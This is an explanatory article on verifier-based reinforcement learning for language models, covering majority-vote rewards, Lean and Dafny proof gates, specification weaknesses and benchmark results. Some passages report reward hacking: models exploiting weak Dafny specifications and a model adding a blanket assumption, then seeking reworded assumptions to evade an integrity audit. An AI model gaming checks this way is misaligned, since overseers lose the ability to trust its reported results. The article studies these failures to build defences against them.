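Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on problems without an answer key. According to *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the model answers each problem several times, and training treats the majority answer as correct. This fails when the majority is wrong. If the majority answer is that six points divide the circle into 32 regions, each update makes 32 more common, although the correct answer is 31.

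*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adding evidence from external tools to TTRL, and describes itself as the first work to add verification to this kind of training. For the circle problem, a tool could place six points and count the regions, giving evidence against the answer 32. But if the same model writes the tool's program, it may repeat its misreading of the problem.

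Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean to test the majority's answer. The procedure for each problem is:

1. The policy writes a group of outputs, and a program extracts their final answers.
2. The most common answer becomes the candidate.
3. The system states formally that this answer is correct and tries to prove it in Lean.
4. If the proof succeeds, outputs with that answer get a reward of one and the others get zero.
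5. If it fails, every output gets a fallback reward.

Testing only one answer per group saves compute but leaves a correct minority answer without a proof attempt.

The fallback reward is needed because a failed proof attempt is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Rewarding the majority answer would bring back the original problem, and giving every output zero would leave the group without a training signal. Chen and colleagues penalise the unproved majority answer and reward the more popular of the other answers, with all rewards adding up to zero. Suppose eight outputs give the answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once, and the attempt to prove 12 in Lean fails. With the penalty setting at 1, each 12 gets −0.25, each 15 gets about 0.33, and the 20 gets 0.

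This rule rewards 15 without any proof. If 12 was correct and Lean ran out of time, training moves the policy towards a wrong answer. Skipping the group would avoid that mistake but lose the group's training signal. The rule also multiplies all the fallback rewards by the majority's share, which should correct confident errors more strongly, but GRPO's scaling removes this common factor.

Despite this, Chen and colleagues report single-attempt accuracy comparable to training on reference answers, and better results when the model gets several attempts. On mathematics, their method also beat the other methods that don't use answer keys. They trained three models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Two are Qwen models, which can improve even with random rewards, so the comparison with training the same models on reference answers is better evidence that the method works than the improvement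 alone.

A faulty translation into Lean can stop Lean from certifying an answer at all, which Chen and colleagues argue is the main effect. It can also make a wrong answer provable. For example, Lin and colleagues' prover could prove both 3 and 6 for the number of children sharing sweets.

The precision of the proof gate, the share of certified answers that are correct, therefore depends on the translation and, as with any verifier, on how often the candidate answer is right. For example, if Lean certifies half of the correct majority answers and 2% of the wrong ones, about 97% of certified answers are correct when the majority answer is right on 60% of problems, and about 57% when it is right on 5%.

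### Answering only when a check succeeds

A system can also withhold its answer unless its reasoning passes a check. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested such a system that doesn't need a formal proof. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a chain of small steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a computation or something given in the problem. Language models judge the steps, and a filter can overrule objections it classifies as pedantic. After a limited number of repairs, the system either certifies the answer or gives no answer.

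The system's main configuration, which uses open models with 14 and 20 billion parameters, certified 35.0% of attempts on 100 difficult science questions from the GPQA set. Of the certified answers, 87.6% matched the answer key. On the 30 AIME problems of 2025, it certified 19 answers (21.1% of attempts), and 18 of them were correct. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the share correct is wide, from 77.8% to 100%.

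The researchers compared this with the much simpler method of asking one model several times and answering only if the votes agree. These are the GPQA results per 100 questions, with tokens counted as text read and written:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or decline | 31 | 4 | 65 | 116,000 |
| Eight attempts, all must give the same answer | 29 | 6 | 65 | 49,000 |
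| Thirty attempts, all that give an answer must agree | 38 | 3 | 59 | 182,000 |

The eight attempts used about as many output tokens as the certifying system but far fewer input tokens. The two methods differed in precision by 4.8 points, which could easily be chance (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5). Thirty attempts did better than certification on both precision and coverage, but used 57% more tokens.

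A single attempt at every question gave 56 right answers per 100. Certification therefore loses about 25 right answers and avoids at most 39 wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 65% as much harm as a right one does good, before counting the extra computing. On MATH problems, where the model was already right 96.7% of the time, certification raised precision by 1.8 percentage points and left 13.3% of attempts unanswered.

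Most of the missing answers are due to technical failures rather than doubts about the reasoning. On AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts ended in an execution error, usually because a model got stuck in its loop, and only two ended in a recorded refusal. In a separate test run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended with an invalid chain of steps that no judge had seen. A better program for building the chains might therefore increase coverage a lot without changing the judges.

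The chains also need checking. When outside models reviewed the certified GPQA chains without the answer key, they accepted only 61% to 68%, depending on how the researchers combined their verdicts. Some rejections may be mistakes, partly because the reviewers saw shortened chains, and no person or proof kernel settled the disagreements. Certified answers matched the key in 52 of 54 cases when the certificate used no extra assumption, compared with 40 of 51 when it relied on one. A user who wants fewer errors could therefore accept only certificates without extra assumptions, but this would reduce coverage by about half.

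### Programs that come with a proof

A formal proof can replace the sampling of inputs in program testing if somebody specifies what the program must do. A precondition is what the program may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition is what it must guarantee about its result. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks them with `requires` and `ensures`. This is an attempt to specify the bill-splitting function, with amounts in cents:

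```dafny
function Sum(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else s[0] + Sum(s[1..])
}

method Split(total: int, people: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires total >= 0 && people >= 1
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |shares| && 0 <= j < |shares|
          ==> shares[i] - shares[j] <= 1
{
  shares := [total];
}
```

The precondition rules out negative bills and empty groups. The postconditions require the shares to add up to the bill and to differ by at most one cent. The program in the last lines meets both for every input, but it is useless because it returns a single share, the whole bill, however many people there are. The specification does not require one share per person, and adding the line `ensures |shares| == people` fixes this.

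A precondition that is too strong causes the opposite problem. If the specification required `total` to be a multiple of `people`, the shop's original function would pass, because it loses a cent only when the bill doesn't divide evenly. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the inputs that trigger the bug.

Models exploit such gaps when training rewards them for it. Tan trained open models to write Dafny programs, and the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited weak specifications. After Tan removed vague and vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work using the verifier's feedback, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The second result is lower but is a better measure of the models' ability to write correct programs.

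### Finding a weak specification

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) tests a specification by checking whether it allows any output other than the program's own. In one example, a function returns the larger of two numbers *a* and *b*, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least *a*. When *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the program returns 5, but the specification would also allow 3. The verifier therefore can't prove that the specification allows only the program's output, and the pair fails the test.

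This test finds the missing line in the bill-splitting example, since [1000] and [334, 333, 333] both meet the weak specification. But the corrected specification would also fail, because it lets anyone pay the extra cent. The test is therefore best for tasks with only one correct output. It also cannot detect a mistake shared by the program and the specification. Zeng and colleagues address that by translating the specification back into English so that a user can compare it with the request.

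Experts also write faulty specifications. Zeng and colleagues report that an earlier analysis found 10% of the specifications in one hand-written Dafny collection to be wrong. They reviewed the collection themselves and found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

### Stopping the model from changing the task

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* freezes the specification and runs an integrity audit on every submission. The audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original, ignoring differences such as spacing. It also looks for commands that tell the verifier to assume something without proof.

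A program gets up to one point for the share of its proof obligations that the verifier can prove. It gets two more if the proof is complete, the specification is unchanged and no assumptions were added. It loses one point for changing the specification and three for adding an assumption. A program that does neither therefore always scores at least as well as one that does either, even if its proof is incomplete.

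Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the rate fell to nearly zero during training. In one case no program could have met the specification, so the model added an assumption that made the verifier accept everything. After the audit penalised this, the model began reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The audit detects assumptions using a list of known commands, so it would miss an assumption made with a command that isn't on the list.

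When the model had to write both the program and its proof, giving credit for partial proofs helped much more than rewarding only complete ones. On held-out DafnyBench tasks, the 35-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.1% to 93.5% with partial credit and to 71.0% without it. Both trained scores come from the checkpoint that did best on those same tasks, which inflates them somewhat.

They then asked the model to repair real Python projects as well as prove a program correct, and used hidden tests to judge the repairs. Of 109 held-out issues, the share resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share with a complete proof rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. Proofs outnumber successful repairs because the verifier checks a separate program that models the required behaviour. A proof about that program can be valid even when the change to the project is wrong, so the hidden tests were still necessary.

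### From Rust code to Lean theorems

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap by proving theorems about a machine translation of the code itself. A model solves a programming problem in Rust, and the tool Aeneas translates the solution into Lean. The researchers keep the solution only if the Rust program passes its tests and the Lean version gives the same outputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed this stage. Assurance that the two versions behave the same still depends on the translator and a finite set of tests.

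A second model then writes a theorem about the Lean program, and the system freezes the theorem. A separate prover, which runs on Anthropic's Fable 5, tries to prove the theorem or its negation and can change only the proof. The comparator tool described earlier checks the result.

The prover had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 sampled theorems. It proved 1,054 (52.7%) and left nearly all the others undecided. It proved 84.1% of the theorems about special cases, such as empty inputs, but only 31.0% of those that fully describe what a program should do, so the 52.7% is not the share of programs proved correct. A model also wrote the theorems, so some may not match what the original problem asked for.

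The same prover has settled almost every problem in older benchmarks. When *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, appeared in 2025, the best model proved only 4.9% of the theorems. Ganguly and colleagues' system proved or refuted all 189. It also proved 588 and refuted nine of the 600 conditions in another benchmark, which is drawn from program verification.

### Who writes the theorem

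In most of these experiments, the model receives the specification. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can write it themselves. An agent receives a Python program and has to write a Lean version, state theorems that describe its intended behaviour, and prove them. The benchmark has 884 tasks, and the main results come from a core set of 602.

The score combines three results between 0 and 1: whether the file compiles, whether the proofs are complete, and how well the theorems match those written by a person. It is the cube root of their product, so one poor result lowers it sharply. Results of 1, 1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.46, while their ordinary average is 0.70.

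Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral v2, a system built for Lean, scored 0.10. Every file from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but their theorems' agreement with the human-written ones averaged at most 0.105. A language model judged that agreement, and scores from a separate check with another model correlated only moderately with human ratings, so the exact figure is uncertain. An agent may also have written a valid theorem that the human author didn't think of.

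Newer models may write better theorems, but the large gap between how often theorems compile and how often they state the right property suggests that a person should write the properties. For the bill-splitting function, a person can write the three postconditions in a few minutes and try them on a bill of 10.00 for three people. The model can then write the program and the proof, which take longer to write and can be checked by the verifier.
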